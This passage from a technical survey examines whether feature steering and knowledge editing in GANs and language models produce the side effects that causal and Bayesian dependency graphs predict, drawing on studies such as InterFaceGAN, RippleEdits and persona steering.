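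A weaker dependency is harder to see. Their graph also has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth. In the dataset, conditioning on an open mouth raises the share of smiling faces from 48% to 76%, whereas intervening to open the mouth should leave it at 48%. They published ten pictures for each case and say this may be too few to show the difference.

CausalGAN shows what the correct results of an edit look like, but not that editing an internal feature would produce them. The researchers supplied the graph and changed explicit labels, which an ordinary network doesn't have.

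### Age and glasses

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, edited faces made by GANs whose designers had supplied no dependency graph. Their method, InterFaceGAN, changes the latent code, the list of 512 random numbers that the generator turns into a face. They generated 500,000 faces, labelled them for five attributes with a separate classifier, and trained a linear classifier for each attribute to predict its label from the code. They scaled each linear classifier's weights to length one to get a direction $n$, and added $\alpha n$ to the code to change the attribute. Making a face older this way could also add glasses or make the face more masculine.

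A short calculation explains why. Suppose an attribute's score is proportional to $n\cdot z$, where the coordinates of the code $z$ are independent and normally distributed with variance one. The correlation between two attributes over random faces is then exactly the cosine of their directions. The measured values come close to this:

| Attributes | Cosine of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
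|---|---|---|
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Smile and glasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Shen and colleagues trace the correlations to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

In this model, adding $\alpha$ times the age direction raises the reading for glasses by $0.38\alpha$. That is also the average difference in glasses between random faces whose age readings differ by $\alpha$. The plain edit therefore meets the observation standard. To meet the isolation standard, Shen and colleagues subtracted the overlap, which for these two attributes gives

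$$n_{\text{age}}-0.38\,n_{\text{glasses}}$$

Moving along this direction leaves the reading for glasses unchanged. However, plain edits can't meet the intervention standard for both features. If ageing causes people to wear glasses, an edit to age should add glasses, but an edit to glasses shouldn't increase age. The dot product of the two directions is the same whichever one we edit, so it can't represent which feature causes the other.

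The model is only an approximation, since the linear classifiers classified age correctly for 75% of random faces and glasses for 80%. It also fails for StyleGAN, a generator that first converts the random code into a second code without a fixed distribution. In the space of these second codes, Shen and colleagues found that moving along the age direction added glasses, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the glasses direction. The projection hardly helped because there was almost no overlap to subtract.

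Researchers can also build the dependencies they want into a generator. In *Learning Interpretable Representations with Informative Entanglements* (IJCAI 2020), Beyazit, Tuncel and colleagues modelled the interactions among a GAN's codes as a Bayesian network in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. They drew the graph themselves and added a training penalty that falls when a code is close to its parents and rises when it is close to non-parent variables.

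Beyazit and colleagues trained a generator on handwritten digits using a graph in which two codes feed a third. The first two codes came to control width and thickness, and the third a mixture of both. With three codes feeding a fourth, the generator learned height, width, thickness and overall size, so a change in size that also widens a digit is an intended effect. But they judged these dependencies by looking at the pictures. Their numerical result, a score of 0.882 against 0.874 for the best competitor, measures how well the method separates independent attributes. The squared difference between two codes is the same whichever one is the parent, so a low penalty is evidence of correlation but not of causation.

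### The graph of the world and the graph of the network

Observations alone don't determine the arrows in these graphs, so someone had to choose them. The reviews fit the chain $Y_1 \to X \to Y_2$ just as well as the original graph. If $Y_1$ has even odds and each later variable matches the one before it with probability 0.8, all eight combinations have the same probabilities as before. But in the chain, praise causes enjoyment, so do($Y_1$ = +) raises the probability of a recommendation to 0.68.

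Kocaoglu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the CelebA labels. A graph with an arrow between every pair of labels reproduced their joint distribution almost perfectly, and so did the same graph with every arrow reversed. Their own, sparser graph was off by about 0.14 in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. We can thus detect a missing dependency from the data without learning its direction. The observation standard is the easiest to apply because it needs only the joint probabilities.

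A second graph describes the network's own computation. Mohammadpour and Franke call its causal relations "within-model causality" and those of the process that produced the training text "behind-data causality". The two can run in opposite directions. Enjoying a meal leads a reviewer to praise it, but a language model has to infer the reviewer's opinion from the word "delicious" and then use that opinion to predict a recommendation.

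Every feature edit is an intervention on the network's graph, but it can have the effect of an observation in the world's graph. If we turn on the feature that reports praise in the text, later layers should treat this as evidence that the reviewer enjoyed the meal and raise the recommendation to 0.68, because they can't distinguish our edit from real praise. To produce 0.5 instead, the network would have to treat the edit as praise inserted by someone who hasn't tasted the food, and ordinary next-token training doesn't teach it to do that for an edited activation.

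### One belief in place of three variables

The network may also have no feature for each node of the world's graph. In the task that Mohammadpour and Franke designed, a model reads the values of $X$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as three tokens in random order and predicts each one from those before it. An ideal predictor needs to remember only which variables it has already read and the log-odds of $X$. With matches at 0.8, one effect shifts these log-odds by

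$$\lambda=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

upwards or downwards. Two effects that agree shift them by 2.77, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94, and two that disagree cancel. A review with praise but no recommendation therefore leaves the predictor in the same state as one with a recommendation but no praise. It doesn't have to remember which was which, because the difference has no bearing on anything it still has to predict.

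Suppose a researcher looks for a "praise" direction in such a network after it has read a single token. A probe may well find one, since praise raises the log-odds of $X$, but that direction could be the network's belief about the meal. Adding 1.39 along it raises the recommendation to 0.68. A better estimate of the direction would not prevent this, because the network stores nothing about praise separate from that belief. Real networks may store more than they need, so researchers would have to test whether praise can be edited in them without changing the recommendation.

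Image generators have a similar freedom. Moran and Aragam distinguish generation, where a model only has to reproduce the distribution of the data, from understanding, where its internal variables have to be the right ones. Suppose pictures depend on two independent, normally distributed variables with variance one, $z_1$ for brightness and $z_2$ for size. A generator could instead use

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

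Suppose an image generator has two independent normal variables with variance one, one controlling brightness and the other size. These can be mixed into two new variables that are also independent and normal with variance one. A generator using the new variables could produce exactly the same range of pictures, but editing either variable would change both brightness and size. Moran and Aragam conclude that recovering the right variables requires either restrictions on the model or richer data, for example from experiments that changed some of the variables.

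### What dependency implies for directions

If the graph of dependencies between concepts in the world shaped the geometry of features, we could predict an edit's side effects from the feature directions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) work out a simplified version of this idea in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume a set of yes-or-no concepts that form a Markov random field, an undirected graph in which each concept is independent of all the others given its neighbours. A context fixes only some concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The next token, "king" or "queen", then reveals the value of every concept.

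The model gives each context $d$ a vector $f(d)$ and each token $c$ a vector $g(c)$, and turns the dot products into probabilities. For two tokens $c^+$ and $c^-$ that differ in a single concept,

$$\log\frac{P(c^+\mid d)}{P(c^-\mid d)}=f(d)\cdot\big(g(c^+)-g(c^-)\big)$$

Jiang and colleagues prove that if this quantity depends only on the concept in every context that leaves the concept open, then the differences between all such pairs are parallel, apart from components that those contexts never use. For example, the difference between "king" and "queen" then points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman". Mutually independent concepts meet this condition. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, also favours parallel differences for dependent concepts, but their proof covers only part of the training problem.

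They also prove that if no path in the graph connects two concepts, the token difference for one is perpendicular to the change in the context vector when the context reveals the other. If each concept has the same direction among contexts as among tokens, the two token differences are perpendicular as well. In their simulations, however, given enough dimensions, the directions came out nearly perpendicular whatever the dependencies were, so perpendicular directions don't necessarily indicate unrelated concepts.

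The restaurant reviews suggest one reason. If each of the eight combinations has its own token, the tokens for "enjoyed, praises, recommends" and "enjoyed, praises, does not recommend" have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.08, a ratio of 4. When praise appears in the context, both probabilities double and the ratio stays at 4. The praise therefore moves the context vector perpendicular to the difference between these two tokens' vectors, even though the total probability of a recommendation rises to 0.68. That total rises because tokens for an enjoyable meal become more likely, and this increase can't be seen by comparing two tokens that both describe an enjoyable meal.

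Perpendicular directions don't guarantee isolation here either. Suppose we steer the last layer with a direction that raises the scores of the four tokens with praise by 2.2 and leaves the other four scores unchanged. The probability of praise rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The proportions within each group of tokens stay the same, so a recommendation still has probability 0.68 with praise and 0.32 without it. Its overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.64, as the observation standard requires. Real tokens provide far less information than these do, which Jiang and colleagues list as one way their conditions can fail for language models.

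There is a further problem with measuring angles at all. If we double one coordinate of every token vector and halve it in every context vector, all the predictions stay the same but the cosines between token vectors change. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a different dot product in 2023, the causal inner product. They chose it so that causally separable concepts, those we can vary freely without changing each other, are perpendicular. In the form that *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives, it is

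$$\langle a,b\rangle_{C}=a\cdot\Sigma^{-1}b$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors across the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes, this is the ordinary dot product after whitening, the same rescaling that LEACE uses. If two coordinates have variance one and a covariance of 0.6, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.51 but a causal inner product of zero.

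Choosing $\Sigma^{-1}$ assumes that readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The method also needs pairs of words that differ in only one concept. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) illustrates this condition with shape and colour, where the change from circle to square must point in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones.

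Causal separability also differs from statistical independence. Age and glasses are separable because every combination exists, but they are correlated. A causal inner product of zero between them would not imply that an edit to one should leave the other unchanged, unless we want the edit to be isolated. The experimental support is also weaker than it first appeared. Golechha and Nandi, cited in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), found that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

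## Edited networks compared with probabilistic predictions

We can check an edit against a dependency graph only if we know the graph, and we rarely know it for ordinary text. In the clearest tests, researchers therefore train a network on data they generated from their own graph.

### A network that follows Bayes's rule

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on triplets of tokens. The tokens in each triplet were the values of one cause and its two effects, as in the restaurant reviews, in random order. The triplets came from three contexts with separate vocabularies, in which an effect matched its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In one context per model, training never required the model to infer the cause from both effects, so it could make that inference in this held-out context only by generalising from the other two.

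They first checked whether the unedited models had learned that the cause screens off one effect from the other. They gave a model the cause and one effect, flipped one of the two values, and measured the change in its prediction of the other effect, in total variation distance. Flipping the given effect should change nothing, and the measured change was no larger than the models' ordinary prediction error. Flipping the cause should change the prediction by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of a match. This expected change averages 0.60 over the three contexts, and the measured average was 0.56.

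Inside each model, one attention layer roughly averages the vectors of the tokens read so far. Both effects move the result along the same direction, which Mohammadpour and Franke call the belief coordinate, one way for + and the other way for −. Opposite effects cancel, but two matching effects leave the coordinate where a single effect would put it, so it records which value of the cause the evidence favours but not how strongly. The strength comes from the final normalisation, because the activation is shorter after two effects than after one, and dividing by a smaller length gives larger log-odds.

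This mechanism was less accurate in the held-out context. The log-odds of the cause were correct after one effect but too small after two effects that agreed, because the activation shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The divergence from the exact probabilities was about ten times the overall average, but still far below that of a random baseline.

Mohammadpour and Franke then edited the belief coordinate and compared the cause with the effect that the model had not yet read. If $\Lambda_X$ and $\Lambda_Y$ are their log-odds, Bayes's rule requires

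$$\tanh(\Lambda_Y/2)=(2p-1)\tanh(\Lambda_X/2)$$

Since $\tanh(\Lambda/2)$ equals $2P-1$, this is another form of the previous section's rule for weaker edits. With $p=0.8$ and a cause that starts at even odds, adding $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.39$ to its log-odds should therefore give probabilities of 0.8 for the cause and 0.68 for each effect, as in the restaurant reviews.

In the experiment, the model had already read one effect. If that effect was −, the first unit of editing cancels it, and a second unit should raise the probability of the cause to 0.8 and that of the other effect to 0.68.

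An edit of one unit moved the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than the ideal amount. The same edit had more influence when the network had read two effects than when it had read one, by the factor that the normalisation predicts. The unread effect followed the formula across the tested range of strengths, most closely where the dependency was strongest. These results are good evidence that editing a feature can cause a side effect of the size that a dependency graph requires.

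However, each log-odds compares only the two tokens for a single variable, so it would not show whether an edit also changed which variable the model predicted would come next.

Much stronger edits might also make the network's outputs differ from the probabilistic predictions. Mohammadpour and Franke describe both log-odds as roughly proportional to the belief coordinate, but under Bayes's rule the effect's probability levels off at 0.8 however certain the cause becomes. If a proportional readout gives 0.68 at one unit, it gives 0.91 at three units, where the correct value is 0.79. The final normalisation may prevent some of this excess, since a large addition also makes the activation longer.

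### Beliefs edited in other networks

Larger or more complicated networks give partial support. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents, and finds that the models represent their beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace. After the experiment copied the contents of a subspace from one sequence into another, the models predicted the next token implied by the copied belief almost as accurately as unedited models predict their own sequences. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the models had learned a function from beliefs to predictions rather than just memorising separate cases.

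Such a test can succeed for the wrong reason. If an edit for "enjoyed the meal" also adds the direction that promotes the word "recommend", the output may be right even though the model has inferred nothing from the meal. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) identifies this problem in pretrained language models, where the subspace that holds a belief also contains information about the next token. It separates the two by editing beliefs along a direction that preserves the next-token prediction, and reports that these edits still have a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

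*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) inserts a belief into a model that makes recommendations. The recommendation changed to the one the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random vector barely changed it. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation, presumably because the model had already used it. An edit in those layers could therefore leave a dependent concept unchanged even if the model had learned the dependency perfectly.

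### A dependent fact that stays the same

A comparison with edited facts had a much worse result. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on sentences about an artificial world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose which facts depended on which, so that, for example, a person's education influenced their occupation and their place of birth influenced their citizenship.

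They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It counts how often each fact appears, and calculates the probability of a dependent fact by averaging over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

$$P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{person})=\sum_{\text{school}}P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,P(\text{school}\mid\text{person})$$

Suppose 60% of people who attended an architecture school become architects, compared with 10% of everyone else. If there is a 10% chance that a person attended the school, their probability of being an architect is $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1=0.15$. If an edit raises the chance of attendance to 95%, the probability of being an architect should rise to 0.575.

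Hase and colleagues edited the transformer's weights, not its features. For each new fact, they fine-tuned a rank-1 update, which adds a matrix built from two vectors to each edited weight matrix. The table covers the edits that should also have changed the most likely value of the dependent fact. The error is the average absolute difference from the Bayesian probability.

| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
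|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation as the edit, other subjects | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependent relation, other subjects | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The correct answer to the dependent question changed with the edit, so a model that kept all its old answers would score zero afterwards. The fall from 97% to 1% is therefore not evidence that the edit destroyed what the model knew about the dependent fact. In one example, an edit changed the university a person had attended. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference. Over all edits, including those that should have left the dependent answer unchanged, accuracy on dependent facts fell from 93% to 76%.

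These edits would score well on the isolation standard, because facts about other subjects hardly changed and the dependent fact mostly stayed the same. They fail the intervention and observation standards, which are equivalent here because the edited fact has no causes in the researchers' graph.

The rank-1 edit may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The unedited transformer had memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts, and may have recalled each occupation directly without using the person's education. Its probabilities were also inconsistent before any edit. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the average error was 0.22. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better.

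*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a requirement for any comparison with a Bayesian ideal. It asks a model for related probabilities in separate conversations and then, as a weaker test, within one conversation. If the model's probabilities are incoherent before an edit, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, a mismatch with the Bayesian prediction afterwards is little evidence about the edit.

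### Consequences of edited facts in pretrained models

Later work on pretrained models has found similar failures. Much of it uses RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark that tests facts related to an edited one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates its questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should now give the new person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. Its answer about who the sibling is should also change when the question uses Prince's full name or refers to him as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about who his mother is should stay the same.

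*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, made with three methods that change a model's weights. The scores are accuracies, so 1 is perfect.

| Question about the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical by-products of the new fact | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the new object, such as the sibling's profession | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
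| The edited fact reached through another subject, such as the record label | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The edited fact under another name for the subject | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unaffected facts about the subject | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT always changed the answer when the question used another name for the subject, but never when the question identified the subject through another fact. We should treat all three methods' scores of zero with some caution, since the model may have been unable to answer such two-step questions before the edit. The last row has the same problem because it lacks a score for the unedited model.

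Some of the higher scores may also overstate how well the edits worked. *PropMEND* (2025) warns that a model can answer some propagation questions by copying from the edited fact. For example, the answer to the question with Prince's full name is the new sibling. Asking for the sibling's profession is a better test because the profession appears nowhere in the edit.

*ChainEdit* (2025) gives a family example in which an edit fails to update a related fact, even though the model contains the information needed to infer it. After an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the model still outputs Rose as Alice's mother. The example's rules make the father's spouse the mother, and the model outputs Mary as Carol's spouse when prompted separately. ChainEdit applies the rule outside the model and then edits in "Alice's mother is Mary" as a second fact. The result is consistent, but the first edit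 did not cause the second change.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such failures. It examines the assumption that when a small, approximately linear update teaches a model a fact, the model also learns the fact's logical consequences. The paper argues that the geometry of such updates conflicts with the structure of logic, so better optimisation alone may not solve the problem. This argument concerns weight updates, whereas a feature edit leaves the weights unchanged, so later layers can still apply whatever rules they have learned.

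Edits can also change facts that should have stayed the same, even in a model that misses an edit's direct consequences. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) traced chains of connected facts outward from an updated one and found that previously correct answers became wrong at every distance from one to five links. The larger models had more persistent errors at long range, and the smallest instruction-tuned model was the most resistant.

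A fair score needs one list of neighbouring facts that should change and another of those that should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) builds these lists for an edit that changes the president of the United States, with the first lady on the first list and the capital and the currency on the second. If an edit gets none of 10 facts right on the first list but 9 of 10 on the second, a combined score of 45% would hide the difference. The lists record only whether a fact should change, whereas the Bayesian comparison also gives how much it should change.

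Researchers can also train a model on text that discusses a new fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares prompting and AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The documents let researchers state a fact together with its context. As a side effect, without extra precautions in training, the fine-tuned model mentioned the new fact too often in answers to unrelated questions.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

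Feature edits need their own theory, since they don't replace a stored fact. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering changes how probable a concept is before the model takes the text into account. For a concept $C$ and a text $x$, Bayes's rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid x)}{P(\text{not }C\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not }C)}+\log\frac{P(x\mid C)}{P(x\mid\text{not }C)}$$

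The first term on the right is the prior log-odds and the second is the evidence from the text.

The derivation assumes that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that a linear probe along the concept's direction $d$ gives the left-hand side. If the activation contains an amount $\beta$ of the concept, the log-odds are $a\beta+b$, where $a$ is the squared length of $d$. Adding $m\,d$ raises $\beta$ by $m$ and the log-odds by $am$. Bigelow and colleagues assign this shift to the prior because it is the same for every text. The arithmetic is also consistent with adding a fixed piece of evidence, which is how we described a unit of belief in the small transformers. For a single concept, the two descriptions lead to the same prediction.

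The account also covers examples in the prompt. A model given $N$ examples of a persona gains evidence for that persona, but each new example adds less than the one before. The total is

$$\log\text{-odds}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the unsteered prior and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how evidence accumulates. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. Suppose $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The persona has a probability of 0.02 without examples and reaches even odds after 16. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the starting probability only to 0.12, but it reduces the number of examples needed to 4.

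Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, such as psychopathy and narcissism. Each persona had 1,000 statements that the model could accept or reject, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples. The researchers fitted the four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it took to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

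These predictions describe averages over many prompts, and the researchers note that the formula fits averages better than raw data. The predictions are therefore compatible with Duan's finding that the same edit can push token scores in very different directions on different passages. The formula also fails outside a limited range of steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one other model, Phi-4-mini.

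The account leaves open what happens to other concepts, since it treats each persona as present or absent and assumes that directions hardly overlap. We can extend it in two ways, which give different answers. If steering really changes the prior for $C$, a second concept $B$ should follow by Bayes's rule:

$$P'(B\mid x)=P(B\mid C,x)\,P'(C\mid x)+P(B\mid\text{not }C,x)\,P'(\text{not }C\mid x)$$

where $P'$ is a probability after the edit. If the directions merely overlap, the log-odds of $B$ from a linear probe instead shift by the same amount in every text.

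We can use the restaurant reviews to distinguish these possibilities. Before we read any of the review, raising the log-odds of an enjoyable meal by 1.39 should raise the probability of a recommendation from 0.50 to 0.68, a shift of 0.75 in log-odds. After we read some praise, the same edit should raise it from 0.68 to 0.76, a shift of 0.43. If the review already states that the reviewer enjoyed the meal, the edit should not change the recommendation at all. Overlap alone would raise the log-odds of a recommendation by 0.75 in all three cases.

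### When steering sadness also raises anger

Stories provide more realistic dependencies than personas. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate the story from 0 to 10 on six emotions (including happy, sad and angry), six genres, and six concepts chosen to have no clear relationship. They steered the model with probe weights or the difference in means.

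Steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered its ratings of happiness. The ratings were compressed into a map with few dimensions, and the distances between concepts on the map were used to predict these side effects. For emotions and genres, steering towards one concept tended to raise the ratings of another more when the two were closer together, with correlations of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. The map did not predict the side effects among the six arbitrary concepts.

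We can't tell from their results whether anger rises by the amount that its correlation with sadness would justify. They publish the correlations between the ratings of different concepts, but don't compare them with the steering effects. We can't tell from the correlation of 0.65 either, because it would be the same if every side effect were twice as large. The distance between two concepts is also the same in both directions, whereas steering sadness may raise anger more than steering anger raises sadness.

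A direct comparison would use the regression slope. If sadness and anger have a correlation of $r$, and their ratings have standard deviations $s_S$ and $s_A$, stories whose sadness is one point higher have anger ratings that are higher by

$$r\,\frac{s_A}{s_S}$$

on average, provided the relationship is roughly linear. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard deviations, an edit that adds 2 points of sadness should add 1 point of anger under the observation standard. An edit that adds 2 points of anger would be too large, and one that adds none would meet the isolation standard.

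Even a perfect match would not prove that the model infers anger from sadness, because the difference in means between sad and other stories already contains anger in proportion to a regression slope, as with the bridge and the city in the travel articles. In this experiment, the difference in means had smaller effects on unintended concepts than probe weights did, but its largest effect on the target was also smaller, so the two methods need to be compared at the same change in sadness.

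### Tracing a departure to its cause

The results above differ from probabilistic predictions in four ways. A concept that should change can stay the same, a concept can change even though it doesn't depend on the edited one, a change can be the wrong size, or the result can vary incorrectly with the text or the strength of the edit. In each case, the network may have learned the wrong dependency, the researcher may have located the wrong feature, or the edit may have changed the right feature incorrectly.

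A useful first test is to put the same information into the text. If a model doesn't predict a recommendation after reading "I loved this meal", the problem is in the network, and we shouldn't expect an edit to do better. If the model does predict one, we can copy the whole activation from that review into a neutral one, then repeat the test copying only the located feature. If only the whole activation makes the model predict a recommendation, the feature is missing something that later layers use. The donor review must not mention a recommendation, or the copied activation could contain the answer directly.

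**Missing consequences.** When editing a fact in a pretrained model fails to change the facts that depend on it, the edit is the most likely cause. It changes one stored fact, while the model recalls the dependent fact separately, as with Alice's mother. In the small transformer of Hase and colleagues, the network is at least as likely to be the cause. We could test this by adding people to the training text with their education but never their occupation. If the unedited network can't predict their occupations from their schools, it never learned the dependency. If it can, the failure comes from the edit or from the separate storage of known occupations. For a feature edit, we could repeat the edit in earlier layers, since the model may have used the feature before the edited layer.

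When features change without a dependency to explain it, and the edit strength is low, the likelier cause is the direction located for the edited feature. Correlated examples may have contaminated that direction, or it may overlap with another feature's. Estimating it again from balanced examples helps tell these apart, because this should remove contamination but not overlap. At high strengths, we should suspect the edit itself, especially if random vectors of the same length do similar damage.

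There may also be a dependency that nobody listed. Braun cites a finding that steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Refusals usually sound negative, so training text could link cheerfulness with compliance, even though being cheerful doesn't make a harmful request acceptable. If prompting for a cheerful tone also reduces refusals, the link is in the network.

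*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead attributes many off-target effects to the edit, because it moves activations in a straight line while concepts lie on curves. If the months form a circle, a straight line from January to July passes through the middle, where no month lies. Comparing this path with one around the circle, with the same start and end, would test the explanation. If the side effects occur only on the straight path, the directions at either end did not cause them.

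A side effect that is too large probably comes from the edit or the located feature. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simplified language model. Steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $\exp(\alpha M(z))$ before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $M(z)$ measures how much more probable the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. Suppose there is one text about the bridge and one without it, and "Francisco" is twice as probable in the first. Starting from the second text, a strength of 1 doubles the token's weight and reproduces the probabilities of the first text exactly. A strength of 3 multiplies the weight by 8, which is more than observing the bridge would justify.

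A side effect that is too small may instead come from the network. In the held-out contexts of the small transformers, for example, even unedited evidence had too little effect. The best experiment would train several networks on text that differs only in how strongly two concepts are correlated, then apply edits with the same effect on the target. With the probabilities from the reviews, raising the probability of the cause from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise that of the effect to 0.62 if cause and effect match 70% of the time, and to 0.74 if they match 90% of the time. Mueller and colleagues could not test this because they varied the correlation only in the data for their SAEs. Mohammadpour and Franke varied it across three contexts in the model's own training data, but only for tiny networks and an artificial language.

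**Dependence on context or strength.** Some dependence on context is correct, since the same edit should affect a recommendation less once the review contains praise. It departs from the probabilistic prediction only if the side effect differs from what Bayes's rule gives for that text. We could group texts by how probable the target was before the edit and compare the side effects across groups. A constant shift in log-odds would suggest that the cause is overlapping directions, and hence the located feature. If texts with the same starting probabilities respond very differently, the cause is more likely to be in later layers of the network.

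When side effects depend on the strength of an edit, the cause is more often the edit itself. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a model may represent belief linearly only within part of its activation space, so a strong enough edit moves the activation outside the region where their formula holds. To test this, we can repeat the edit with values copied from real texts that express the concept more and more strongly. If the side effects follow Bayes's rule with the copied values but become erratic when we add a long vector, the unnatural activation is the cause. If they depart from the rule with the copied values too, we should test the located feature. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) runs this kind of feature test on networks trained on a random process whose states the researchers know. A proposed internal state passes only if it reproduces the transitions between states in new data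 and if interventions on it change the predictions as the true process requires.

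## Ways to confine an edit and what they cost

Balancing the examples can clean up an estimated direction, but an overlap between two features remains and needs a different remedy.

### Subtracting the protected direction

The simplest option is to subtract the overlap, as Shen and colleagues did for age and glasses. If $d$ is the bridge direction and $u$ the city direction, both of length one and with a cosine of $c$, the edit uses

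$$r = d - c\,u$$

and leaves the city's reading at this layer unchanged. The remainder has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. At a cosine of 0.3 it keeps 95% of the original length, but at 0.9 it keeps only 44%.

Multiplying the short remainder $r$ by 2.3 restores its length to one, but the resulting vector raises the bridge reading by only 0.44, because most of the bridge direction lies along the city direction. Matching the original edit's effect on the bridge reading requires multiplying $r$ by 5.3, which makes the vector 2.3 times as long as the original. In an earlier experiment, doubling the length of a random vector roughly quadrupled the change in next-token probabilities. By that rule, an edit 2.3 times as long would cause about five times as much general disturbance.

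Subtraction can also correct a contaminated direction if the protected direction is itself uncontaminated. For the travel articles, the difference in means was $u_1 + 0.5\,u_2$, and subtracting its component along $u_2$ leaves the pure bridge direction $u_1$. But if we estimate the city direction from the same articles, we get about $u_2 + 0.2\,u_1$. Subtracting the component along this estimate leaves a direction proportional to $u_1 - 0.2\,u_2$, so steering towards the bridge also suppresses the San Francisco feature.

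Subtraction also leaves the effect of later layers in place, because it removes only the overlap term of the spread formula. If a later neuron takes the bridge feature as input and adds to the city feature, it will still do so. To cancel the later layers' term as well, we would have to subtract the component along $e_j + J_g(h)^{\top} e_j$, a direction that differs from text to text.

Subtraction can also remove part of the target's meaning when one concept includes the other. Suppose the direction for "dog" is the sum of an "animal" direction and a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. Protecting "animal" by subtracting its direction leaves only the second part, and if a later layer depends on both, the model may not write about a dog at all. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a similar pair of directions, one for giving in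 to an unsupported objection and one for changing an answer when the evidence justifies it. They overlap because both involve changing an answer. The paper subtracts the second from the first, but presents this as a preliminary test on a single multiple-choice benchmark.

### Subtracting only part of the overlap

In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on image generators. To erase one cartoon character or artistic style while keeping others, they built a subspace from the directions of the concepts to keep. Full subtraction of this subspace protected those concepts but weakened the erasure, and Snoopy was still recognisable after they tried to erase him.

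Their solution is to subtract only part of the overlap. If the erasure direction has a cosine of $c$ with the protected subspace, they remove a share $1-c^2$ of the overlapping component, then rescale the result to length one. Their formulas give these values:

| Cosine with protected subspace | Cosine with original direction, full subtraction | Cosine with original direction, partial subtraction | Cosine with protected subspace, partial subtraction |
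|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The rule removes nearly all of the overlap between two concepts when it is small, but hardly any when it is large. This keeps the edit effective but sacrifices most of the protection against side effects when the concepts are hardest to separate.

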